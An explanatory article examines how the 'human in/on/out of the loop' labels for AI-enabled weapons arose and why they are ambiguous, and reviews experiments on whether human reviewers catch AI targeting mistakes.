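# The human role in AI-enabled warfare, beyond "in the loop" and "on the loop"

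## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" mean?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find, choose and attack targets, and the human role varies from system to system. The software may be part of a weapon, such as a gun that tracks and shoots down incoming missiles, or it may run in a headquarters, where it searches drone video for vehicles and proposes some of them as targets. Officials, lawyers and engineers usually describe the human role with three phrases. A human is *in the loop* if the system attacks only after a person approves the attack. A human is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop*, which some authors call "off the loop", if the system selects and attacks targets with no person able to approve or stop it during the action.

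### The control loop

The loop in these phrases comes from control engineering. A thermostat reads a room's temperature, switches on the boiler if the room is too cold, and keeps reading the temperature until the room is warm, when it switches the boiler off. Engineers call this sequence of sensing, deciding, acting and sensing again a control loop. The loop needs a return path, which here is the boiler's effect on the temperature that the thermostat reads next. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes information flowing in from sensors and instructions flowing back out to actuators, the motors, valves or switches that change something in the world.

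A person can make the decisions in a loop. For example, a sailor steering by compass reads the heading, turns the wheel and reads the heading again, so the loop runs through the sailor. If an autopilot steers instead, the loop runs without a human.

Pedelty (1965), in *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications*, written for the US space agency NASA, divided control systems into those that contained "a human in the loop" and those that did not. In his account, engineers first got a system working with a human in the loop, then worked out what the human did to control it, and finally designed machinery to do the same. If the machinery was precise and reliable enough, they could remove the human. Otherwise the human stayed, with less tedious work to do. Pedelty's example was the aircraft autopilot, which held the aircraft steady and could sometimes follow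 a radio beam, while the pilot planned the flight and looked out for other aircraft, severe weather and obstructions. The pilot was a working part of the system, kept because no machine could yet supply the same judgment. Pedelty expected machines to take over more of the pilot's duties as sensors and actuators improved.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied an arrangement between manual control and full automation that he called supervisory control. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan define it in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* as a process in which an operator from time to time gives a computer commands and receives feedback from it, while the computer directly runs the task.

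Underwater work shows why this is useful. An operator on a ship could use a joystick to guide a robot arm on the seabed, joint by joint, through murky water. Or the operator could order the computer to unscrew a nut. The computer then turns the arm, measures the force on it and repeats this until the nut comes free, while the operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong. This second method has two loops, a fast one between the computer and the arm and a slower one between the operator and the computer. Cummings and colleagues saw the same shift in military work, where operators of missile systems such as Tomahawk and Patriot had moved from direct manual control towards planning and higher-level decisions.

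In everyday speech, being "in the loop" means being kept informed. Wilson and colleagues point out that research on pilots often uses the phrase this way, so a pilot who is "out of the loop" has lost track of what the automation is doing. In weapons policy, however, the phrase mainly concerns control, meaning whether a person's approval or veto changes what the weapon does.

### From engineering into weapons policy

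Military officials were using the phrase for weapons well before today's AI. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces it from Pedelty into national security policy, citing British Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge among others. Burridge argued in a 2003 journal article that commanders and analysts had to stay in the loop because the law of armed conflict creates an expectation that a human makes the last assessment before an attack. The US Air Force expected people to move increasingly from "in" to "on" the loop, where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions.

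The definitions that later writers cite come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the campaign group wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorted robotic weapons into three categories:

- Weapons with a human in the loop are "robots that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command".
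- Weapons with a human on the loop can do so "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions".
- Weapons with a human out of the loop are robots "capable of selecting targets and delivering force without any human input or interaction".

South Korea tested a sentry robot, the SGR-1, on its border with the North. Its sensors detected people and alerted a command centre, where soldiers decided whether to fire its machine gun or grenade launcher, so a human was in the loop. The US Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch and is therefore in the loop. In automatic mode, the operator has, according to Cummings and colleagues, about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, and is therefore on the loop. If a munition flies over an area, detects a radar and dives at it with no radio link to anyone, the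 human is out of the loop.

Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous weapon" for all out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons whose supervision was too limited to make much difference. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons uses slightly different categories. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched on-the-loop weapons to the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and out-of-the-loop weapons to its "autonomous weapon system". But "autonomous weapon system" also covers supervised weapons, because the directive applies the term to any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, even if an operator is able to override it.

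The vocabulary spread quickly. Among lawyers, *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) addressed Human Rights Watch's position the year after it appeared. Among commanders, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US command that defends North America, told a Senate committee in 2020 that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that decisions could keep up with events (quoted in DiNapoli). In 2024 the White House prohibited government agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to the President's decisions on nuclear weapons. Pedelty had used the phrase for a job that machinery could not yet do, whereas the White House used it for a job that officials wanted to reserve for people whatever the machinery could do.

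### Boyd's cycle

Military writers also use "the loop" to mean the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop, which has little to do with thermostats. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, described combat as a contest between opponents who each repeat this cycle. The side that completes it faster acts on a current picture of events while its opponent is still responding to an old one.

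Boyd's diagram in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* is more complicated than the four words suggest. Observation takes in outside information and unfolding circumstances. Orientation is where people make sense of what they have observed, and Boyd included previous experience, cultural traditions, genetic heritage and new information in it. He labelled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test", and both feed back into observation. He also drew arrows straight from orientation to action, which allow for a practised pilot who reacts without stopping to decide.

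A control loop serves a goal set from outside, like the temperature on a thermostat, while Boyd's loop describes how a pilot, a staff or a whole force changes its understanding during a fight against someone who is trying to confuse it. People mix the two up because both are cycles that begin with gathering information and end with action, and a targeting computer can have a place in either. A person who approves every launch by a missile battery is in that battery's control loop, even if software does nearly all the observing and much of the orienting for the headquarters above it.

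Discussions of "hyperwar" conflate the two loops. The American Security Project, a US research organisation, quotes the retired Marine general John Allen and the technology founder Amir Husain, who defined hyperwar in 2017 as conflict with almost no human decision-making in Boyd's loop. Removing nearly all human decisions from that loop is a much larger change than switching one weapon to its automatic mode.

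### From a commander's aim to an attack

An attack usually begins long before anyone fires. US joint doctrine, the common guidance for the American armed services, describes deliberate targeting as a six-step cycle. Suppose enemy artillery is shelling a town and a commander wants it to stop.

1. **Objectives and guidance.** The commander sets the aim, which is to end the shelling, and the limits, for instance that nobody may strike near the hospital without the commander's permission. Software can supply forecasts and background, but the aim is the commander's.
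2. **Target development and prioritisation.** Analysts study how the guns get their shells and find a warehouse where trucks load every night. They check what else the building contains and who lives nearby, and then put it forward as a possible target. This is target nomination. Software can enter here on a large scale: it can search images for trucks, match radio signals to places, and nominate and rank targets itself.
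3. **Capabilities analysis.** Planners compare ways of dealing with the warehouse, such as a large bomb, a smaller one, or cutting the road that leads to it. Software can estimate the damage and the likely civilian harm for each, and recommend a weapon.
4. **Commander's decision and force assignment.** The commander approves the strike and gives it to an air squadron. Software can match aircraft to targets and present a ranked list of options.
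5. **Mission planning and execution.** The crew plans the route, checks that the warehouse is still what the analysts believed it to be, and attacks. Software can plan the flight, recognise the building and guide the bomb. With an autonomous weapon, it can also select the target and start the attack.
6. **Assessment.** Analysts find out whether the shells are gone, whether the shelling has stopped and whom the strike harmed. Software can compare images from before and after. The answers go back to the commander, who may change the aim or order another strike.

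In practice the steps overlap, and late information can send planners back to an earlier one. If a mobile rocket launcher appears while the aircraft is in the air, the people involved go through a shortened version of the steps in minutes: they find the launcher, fix its position, track it, choose a way to attack it, engage it and assess the result.

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever mix of people and software prepared it. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything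 feasible to verify a target, choosing means that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

The six steps also help distinguish an autonomous weapon from a decision support system. A decision support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people, but fires nothing itself. It works mostly in the second, third, fourth and sixth steps, and a person always comes between its recommendation and an attack. An autonomous weapon is distinctive for what it does in the fifth step. The same image-recognition program could support a decision about the warehouse when connected to an analyst's screen, or form part of an autonomous weapon when connected to the guidance and fuse of a munition. Pedelty made a similar distinction in 1965 among systems that gather and analyse data, between those in which a person made the final decision and those that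 would one day operate entirely by themselves.

### Finer scales

Engineers had more detailed ways to describe the division of work long before Human Rights Watch set out its three categories. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed ten levels of automation. In the form that engineers commonly use, they run as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
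|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer's own rules call for it |
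| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

Patriot's semi-automatic mode fits level 5 and its automatic mode level 6. A decision support system that proposes a list of targets falls somewhere between levels 2 and 4. From level 7 up, the computer acts without waiting for human input, and the levels differ in how much the person finds out afterwards.

A single number can't show that designers have automated some parts of a job more than others. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the job into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. In the warehouse example, drones might collect images with little human help and software might pick out the trucks, while a commander decides with only a few options on a screen and a pilot releases the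 bomb by hand. The system would be highly automated in the first two functions but not in the other two.

More automation does not always make the operator's job easier. According to Cummings and colleagues, too high a level can cause problems such as loss of skill, poor awareness of the situation and difficulty taking over after a failure, while too low a level can cause problems such as overload, boredom and inconsistent work. They compared two displays for assigning missiles to missions. The level 2 display gave operators detailed information with some basic filtering. The level 3 display used a search algorithm to narrow the choices and showed the result graphically. In preliminary trials, military users generally found that the level 2 display created too much work and that the level 3 display left out too much for them to understand the problem fully.

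## Why can one weapon be in, on and out of the loop at once?

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels and the three loop labels both assume that everyone agrees which task the person and the computer are sharing. On the seabed, agreeing is easy because the task is to undo the nut. An attack contains many tasks, some inside others, so the label for the human role can change with the task a speaker has in mind.

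### The AMRAAM missile

Joseph Chapa, a US defence official, made this point in the magazine Providence in 2024 with an old and familiar weapon. The AMRAAM (advanced medium-range air-to-air missile) entered service in 1991. A pilot uses it like this:

1. The aircraft's radar picks up an object in the air, which pilots call a track.
2. The pilot works out, by various means, that the track is hostile.
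3. The pilot releases the missile.
4. The missile flies to a volume of space set in advance and switches on its own radar.
5. The missile picks up the track, calculates the best course to intercept it, and destroys it.

With the same missile and the same pilot, whether the human is in the loop depends on which steps the loop includes. If the loop is the missile's steering, it covers only the last two steps and the human is out of it. If it includes the pilot's decision to attack this track, the human is in it. Chapa had heard officials assure audiences many times that Pentagon policy always requires a human in the loop. He replied that this has never been the policy, and that people who use the phrase often don't say which loop they mean.

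An obvious answer is that only the loop for choosing targets matters, since few people worry about how a missile steers and many worry about who picks its target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons roughly follows this approach. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its examples include "fire and forget" missiles and homing munitions that lock on after launch, a description that fits the AMRAAM. Human Rights Watch's definitions are also based on selecting targets and delivering force, so they would put the AMRAAM in the loop.

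So for this missile, naming the decision resolves the ambiguity, but the word "loop" does not specify which decision is meant. Even then, the missile does some of the selecting, because the pilot chose a track on the aircraft's radar and the missile has to find the same target again with its own.

### An aircraft that takes plays

The AMRAAM fits two of the three labels, but an uncrewed aircraft that takes orders from a fighter pilot can fit all three. The US Air Force is developing such aircraft, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2021 that the pilot would be "essentially calling plays", as in American football, for a formation of perhaps five of these aircraft, according to Air Force Times' *How autonomous wingmen will help fighter pilots in the next war* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates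 command of 'wingman' fighter drone* describes a test in which an F-22 pilot gave tactical commands to a YFQ-44A drone, whose software turned them into a series of tasks and manoeuvres.

People have given the pilot's role in this kind of arrangement every available label:

- **In the loop.** Programme officials told ExecutiveGov that they had built the programme around a human in the loop, since the aircraft is not designed to fire weapons on its own.
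- **On the loop.** New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* used this label for a November 2025 demonstration, because the F-22 pilot supervised the drone and could intervene but did not approve every action.
- **Out of the loop.** DiNapoli cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, who applied this label to a person who gives only the initial order.

The three labels may each be right about a different task. The operator decides whether to release the weapon (in the loop), supervises the flying (on the loop), and has no part in the many small choices the software makes after the order (out of the loop).

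In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AMRAAM at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. According to an executive of Anduril, its manufacturer, the software took in a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired (quoted in Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). In its press release, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promised that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons". In the same release, a general said that they can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if the order counts as the decision and everything between the order and the launch counts as carrying it out.

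An Australian test in December 2025 had a similar structure. A crewed fighter identified and tracked a target drone, an operator on a separate E-7A radar aircraft authorised the attack, and an uncrewed MQ-28 fired the missile, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025). Boeing (2025), which makes the MQ-28, called this an "autonomous weapon engagement". The missile was again an AMRAAM, so its loop was nested inside the aircraft's.

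People clearly selected the target for the Australian shot. It is less clear who selects the targets in a broad play. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a pilot who tells the drone to watch for enemy air defences and engage them while the pilot deals with enemy fighters. This could count as selecting a specific group of targets, or as only describing a kind of target and leaving the selection to the aircraft.

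### DiNapoli's four objections

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives four reasons why the Department of Defense should stop evaluating AI by the loop labels. He would replace the labels with a standard of meaningful human control.

DiNapoli begins by noting that it is hard to say where a loop starts and ends. He gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the traffic ahead. If the loop is driving the car, the driver who steers and switches the system on and off is in the loop. If the loop is only managing speed and distance, the driver is on it. Specialists differ even more widely over weapons. DiNapoli quotes James Baker, who argues in *The Centaur's Dilemma* that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine. By that reasoning, an out-of-the-loop weapon could not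 exist. Rasmussen, however, considers a commander out of the loop after ordering an attack and leaving the machine to carry it out.

Marra and McNeil already made this complaint in 2013. In *Understanding “the Loop”*, they called the language of the debate "too imprecise" to show how drones differ from earlier weapons. They also assumed that everyone meant Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop. DiNapoli points out that people applied the loop to automated systems before Boyd's version existed, so writers do not agree on which kind of loop they mean. They also disagree on the labels. *Killer Instinct*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, uses "human on-the-loop" for weapons that depend on direct human control of every firing decision. Those weapons would have a human in the loop by Human Rights Watch's definitions.

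DiNapoli expects the problem to grow as general-purpose AI replaces tools built for one job. People can identify the loop in an aircraft that only flies from one point to another. If the aircraft's software also watches for threats, changes the route and responds to surprises, the boundaries between its tasks are much harder to draw. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) likewise argue that growing autonomy can erode the decision loop itself.

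DiNapoli also objects that the labels require a person to be present in the decision but set no minimum for what that person knows or does. He borrows an example from the campaign group Article 36, in which an operator presses "fire" whenever a light comes on and has no other information. That operator is in the loop because the weapon cannot fire without the button, but a piece of wire could do the same job. Legal scholars have listed nine roles that a human in the loop may play, including the "warm body" who is there to preserve a human job.

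C-RAM is a real case that comes close. This US Army gun detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre shells at them. An operator certifies the target, usually in a very short time. A former operator described the job as just pressing the button that authorises the weapon to track and destroy the projectile. DiNapoli contrasts this with the philosopher Peter Asaro's proposal that a legitimate decision to kill requires a trained, well-informed and accountable human with enough time to deliberate. The loop labels don't cover any of these conditions. Human Rights Watch evidently saw this gap in 2012, because it counted on-the-loop weapons with very limited supervision as fully autonomous. That required a judgment about the quality of supervision, which its categories didn't include.

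People also play a role before any operator touches a system, when they design, test and buy it. DiNapoli gives the example of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died. The Navy's first investigation blamed the crew for complacency, over-confidence and failure to follow procedures. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The ship was in a mode that let other stations take over the steering, and control passed inadvertently from the helm to a neighbouring station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. A 2019 report by the news organisation ProPublica, which DiNapoli quotes, found no known consequences for anyone responsible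 for developing or deploying the technology.

The *McCain* case supports part of this objection, because it shows that investigators can focus on the last people to touch a system and miss the earlier choices that set them up to fail. It does not show that talk of loops causes this, since a navy could blame a crew without knowing the phrase. Others also stress the importance of earlier choices, for different reasons. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, expects far more from experts with varied skills throughout a system's development and life than from any human on the loop. Heather Roff, who helped to develop the idea of meaningful human control, argues in *Magnifying human confusion*, written for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that nobody has ever had absolute physical control over a weapon after releasing it, whether from a sling, a longbow or a missile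 silo. She locates control in the processes and rules that people create for using weapons. She warns that insisting on a person at the trigger could lead a force to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate system that would do less harm.

DiNapoli's last objection, which he thinks may be the most fundamental, is that the labels define the human by the machine. Chapa had earlier made this point from the wording, arguing that a human "in" a loop suggests that the machine already has a task and that the remaining question is where to fit the person. Chapa would first define the human's task and then ask where a machine could help. For the warehouse full of shells, that means starting with what the commander has to judge, such as whether stopping the shelling justifies the danger to people living nearby, and then deciding what software could contribute. Someone who starts from the loop would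 instead take the target-nominating software as given and look for a place to add a reviewer.

Pedelty's history gives this objection some support, because the engineers he describes kept a human only where no machine could yet do the job. But it is the least serious of the four objections, because a design team that started from the commander's task could still call the commander "in the loop".

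### A loop with no way back

Wilson and colleagues criticize the loop metaphor itself, arguing that most AI decision systems lack the return path that defines a control loop. Information comes in from many places, and nobody routinely expects the resulting decision to flow back to each of them. A person who reviews the output is therefore at one point on a path that leads onward rather than back to those sources.

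The everyday meaning of "in the loop" makes this harder to notice. In that sense, a person in the loop receives information but does not normally have to act on it, whereas a control loop produces an instruction by default. A vendor who advertises a "human in the loop" may mean someone who is kept informed, while the buyer imagines someone who is part of the control loop. Wilson and colleagues call the result "humanwashing", after greenwashing, the practice of making a product look kinder to the environment than it is. They also see a legal incentive for it, because some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Adding a person, even one who does nothing, can mean that those rights no longer apply.

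They accept that some systems do contain a loop, such as robots under remote supervision and systems in which people correct a program's answers and the program learns from the corrections. But this learning loop exists to improve the program, and doesn't give anyone oversight of a particular decision. They also don't think it helps to speak of "computers in the loop", as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has suggested to put people at the centre, because the phrase still implies a loop where there is none and reduces the many ways of combining people and machines to positions along one line.

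Wilson and colleagues write about decision systems in general, and their argument applies to some military systems better than others. An AMRAAM homing on an aircraft is a control loop in the full engineering sense, because each turn changes what its radar receives next. Software that nominates the warehouse after combining drone video with intercepted radio signals has no comparable feedback to its sources. The wider operation does have a feedback loop, because analysts assess the strike and report to the commander, but that loop runs through people and may close only after the warehouse has been destroyed. The objection therefore applies mainly to decision support systems, and more to the software's recommendation than to the whole operation.

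### Positions over, beside and after the loop

Another response is to keep the loop and add more places to stand. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a British training card made in collaboration with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, lists three further positions:

- A human *over the loop* has strategic oversight without detailed control, and may have less information or less ability to intervene than one on the loop.
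- A human *beside the loop* works in partnership with the system, for example by giving strategic guidance that the system interprets and carries out by itself.
- A human *after the loop* reviews the operation and gives feedback once it is over.

These labels cover people the usual three leave out. "Over" describes a commander who sets limits and watches the general course of events, "beside" describes shared work, and "after" describes the people who assess a strike and learn from it. They do less well against the four objections.

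| Objection | Over | Beside | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can say where the loop is | Not met: it shades into "on" | Not met: a pilot calling plays could be beside, over or on | Partly met: it is clear that the action has ended, but not which action |
| No threshold of quality | Not met: it allows for less information and sets no minimum | Not met: the human's share can be any size | Not met: a review can be a formality |
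| Upstream people disappear | Partly met: it includes senior commanders but not designers or testers | Not met | Partly met: feedback can reach designers in time for the next operation |
| The machine comes first | Not met | Partly met: both contribute to one goal | Not met |

A person who is only after the loop, reviewing an attack once it is over, also cannot affect that attack. The human is therefore out of the loop for that attack, however good the later report is.

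The card warns that some of these positions may need to be combined, that human involvement can change during an operation, and that all of the positions depend on how narrowly or broadly someone defines the loop. It repeats Chapa's AMRAAM example to illustrate this. Roff is more critical and considers phrases such as "overseeing the loop" and "wider loop" part of the confusion. Adding positions allows a more detailed description once people agree on what the loop includes, but it doesn't help them reach that agreement.

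### Where the labels work

Still, the basic labels mark an important difference. Suppose the operator faints just as the system finds a target. If the human is in the loop, the system waits for approval and does not attack. If the human is on the loop, the attack goes ahead because nobody vetoes it. If the human is out of the loop, the operator's state makes no difference. A commander, or a legislator with no engineering training, can therefore tell from the label who has to act for the system to use force and who has to act to prevent it.

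In a shorter essay of the same title for the Brookings Institution, Marra and McNeil (2012) called the difference between approval and veto "more than semantic". They cited legal research on default rules suggesting that the choice of default may affect the outcome. They also objected to calling humans "in" or "out" of the loop without further detail, since a machine may go through hundreds or thousands of loops in a single mission. They proposed regulating the loops separately. A drone might complete a loop alone if the only result is flight through empty airspace, but need permission or face a veto if the result affects people.

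Specifying which decisions a human must approve defines the limits of the loop better than adding more positions does. The rule "a human must approve each decision to fire at a crewed aircraft" is specific enough for a force to write down and an inspector to check, unlike the vague "a human in the loop". The other objections remain, since the person who approves might still be pressing a button whenever a light comes on.

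DiNapoli allows that loops may be useful for describing solitary, isolated and defined decisions. In war, the release of nuclear weapons is about the closest example, because in the United States the decision belongs to one known person, the President. Chapa found only one mention of a human in the loop in all of the Pentagon's strategy and policy, the nuclear commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. There the phrase can set a clear limit, since a machine that launched without the President's decision would plainly break the commitment. But the commitment also covers actions critical to *informing* that decision. Those could include the work of many analysts, sensors and programs, so someone would again have to say where the loop begins.

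## Does a person who must approve each attack catch the machine's mistakes?

A person who must approve each attack can stop the software's mistakes, but only the ones they notice. Article 36's imagined operator, who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on, would notice none. Real reviewers usually see more than a light, and experiments since 2022 give some idea of how many more mistakes they catch.

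### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately against other evidence. It saves people the effort of gathering and weighing information themselves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. People make an error of commission when they act on the machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

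Suppose an analyst reviews warehouses that software has nominated for attack. If the software mistakes a bakery with night deliveries for an ammunition store and the analyst approves the attack, the analyst makes an error of commission. If the building is an ammunition store but the software misses the family sleeping next door, and the analyst doesn't look because no warning appeared, the analyst makes an error of omission. Requiring approval mainly guards against errors of commission, because it gives the analyst a nomination to reject. To avoid an error of omission, the analyst has to look for problems without being prompted.

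Better software can make people worse at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has approved 200 correct target nominations in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

People also reject good advice. Some prefer their own judgment despite evidence that an algorithm is more reliable, which researchers call algorithm aversion. This can also kill civilians. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

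### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested both tendencies in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In each round they gave an answer, usually received advice from a "team member", and could then change their answer.

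The researchers randomly varied three things about the advice: whether it came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice, and their first answer was final.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. In the researchers' statistical model, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched to follow its advice 20% of the time, people in the middle 25%, and people with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants who had got every practice round right switched on the AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got every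 one wrong.

These figures measure how much advice changes people's answers, not how often people accept a mistake. Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the adviser well. The figures also include many rounds in which the adviser agreed with the person, who therefore had no reason to switch.

The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues is more directly relevant to approval. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked only at the easier rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice, where enough of the aircraft was visible for a careful person to identify it. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill in the practice rounds, they found that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of civilians switched to the AI's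 wrong answer.

Both rates probably understate how readily people deferred to the AI, because the number of rounds implies that they include cases in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to change. But this can't easily explain why the cadets did better. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, so they probably started with more right answers that they could have changed to wrong ones.

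Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets made fewer errors because of their military education and exposure to AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets were volunteers who took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. In the statistical model, being a cadet predicted fewer errors, while knowledge of AI, trust in it and practice scores did not.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A misleading test report might therefore fool trained people more than untrained ones.

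The study provides less evidence about distrust. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds for both groups, but judging from the counts, this appears to include many people who already had the right answer and kept it. They also could not test errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they could correct an answer. The cadets are future officers with no experience of approving real attacks.

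### Deciding whether to kill

Simulated decisions to kill are less reassuring. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to decide whether an armed drone should fire at each of 12 destinations. At each destination, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire. Beforehand, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

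The robot's opinion was worthless because it agreed half the time and disagreed half the time, whatever the right answer was. Participants did not know this, although the robot's introduction warned them that it could make mistakes.

| | 135 students | 423 online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First identification was correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
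| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identification was correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants' first answers were more often right than wrong, so changing them when the robot randomly disagreed introduced more errors than it corrected. The online group's final answers were less accurate than random guessing. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was also random. People changed their identification in 67.9% of cases when a talking humanoid disagreed and in 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed by text, so the robot's appearance made little difference.

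Participants in both versions were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to persuade people to harm someone than to persuade them not to.

The most important difference from the aircraft test may be that people in the drone test couldn't check their answers. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the picture with a guide. In the drone test, the symbol had disappeared, so participants had to rely on memory, and they rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100 on average. It is reasonable for someone in that position to defer to an adviser who seems competent. Horowitz and Kahn's results weakly support this explanation, since their harder rounds raised switching by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

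Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military target identification, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise. But their participants had one advantage over many real reviewers, because they gave their own answer before hearing the robot's. An analyst who opens a list of target nominations sees the machine's answer first.

### Advisers people have worked with for months

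People may still defer to an adviser's recommendations after working with it for months. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then faced an imaginary wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians and none of the soldiers to saving all the soldiers and none of the civilians. After the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice (49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

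The dilemma has no correct answer, so this experiment can't show whether anyone would catch a mistake. It does suggest that people are swayed because they receive advice, and only partly, if at all, because a machine gives it. Several cadets with the robot wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet their group was swayed as much as the other group. A reviewer who claims to be sceptical of AI may therefore be no harder to sway.

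Long use of an AI system could also weaken a reviewer's own judgment. In 2023 civilian experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and even extended the bias to ambiguous cases. If military reviewers learn in the same way, switching off faulty software would not immediately restore their independent judgment.

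### The US Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested AI advisers with working military personnel in trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The first brought operators and software developers together in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. Henley (2025) reported for the Air Force that in the second, later that year, machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The third included seven teams, six of them from industry, alongside partners from Canada and the United Kingdom, according to ClearanceJobs (2026).

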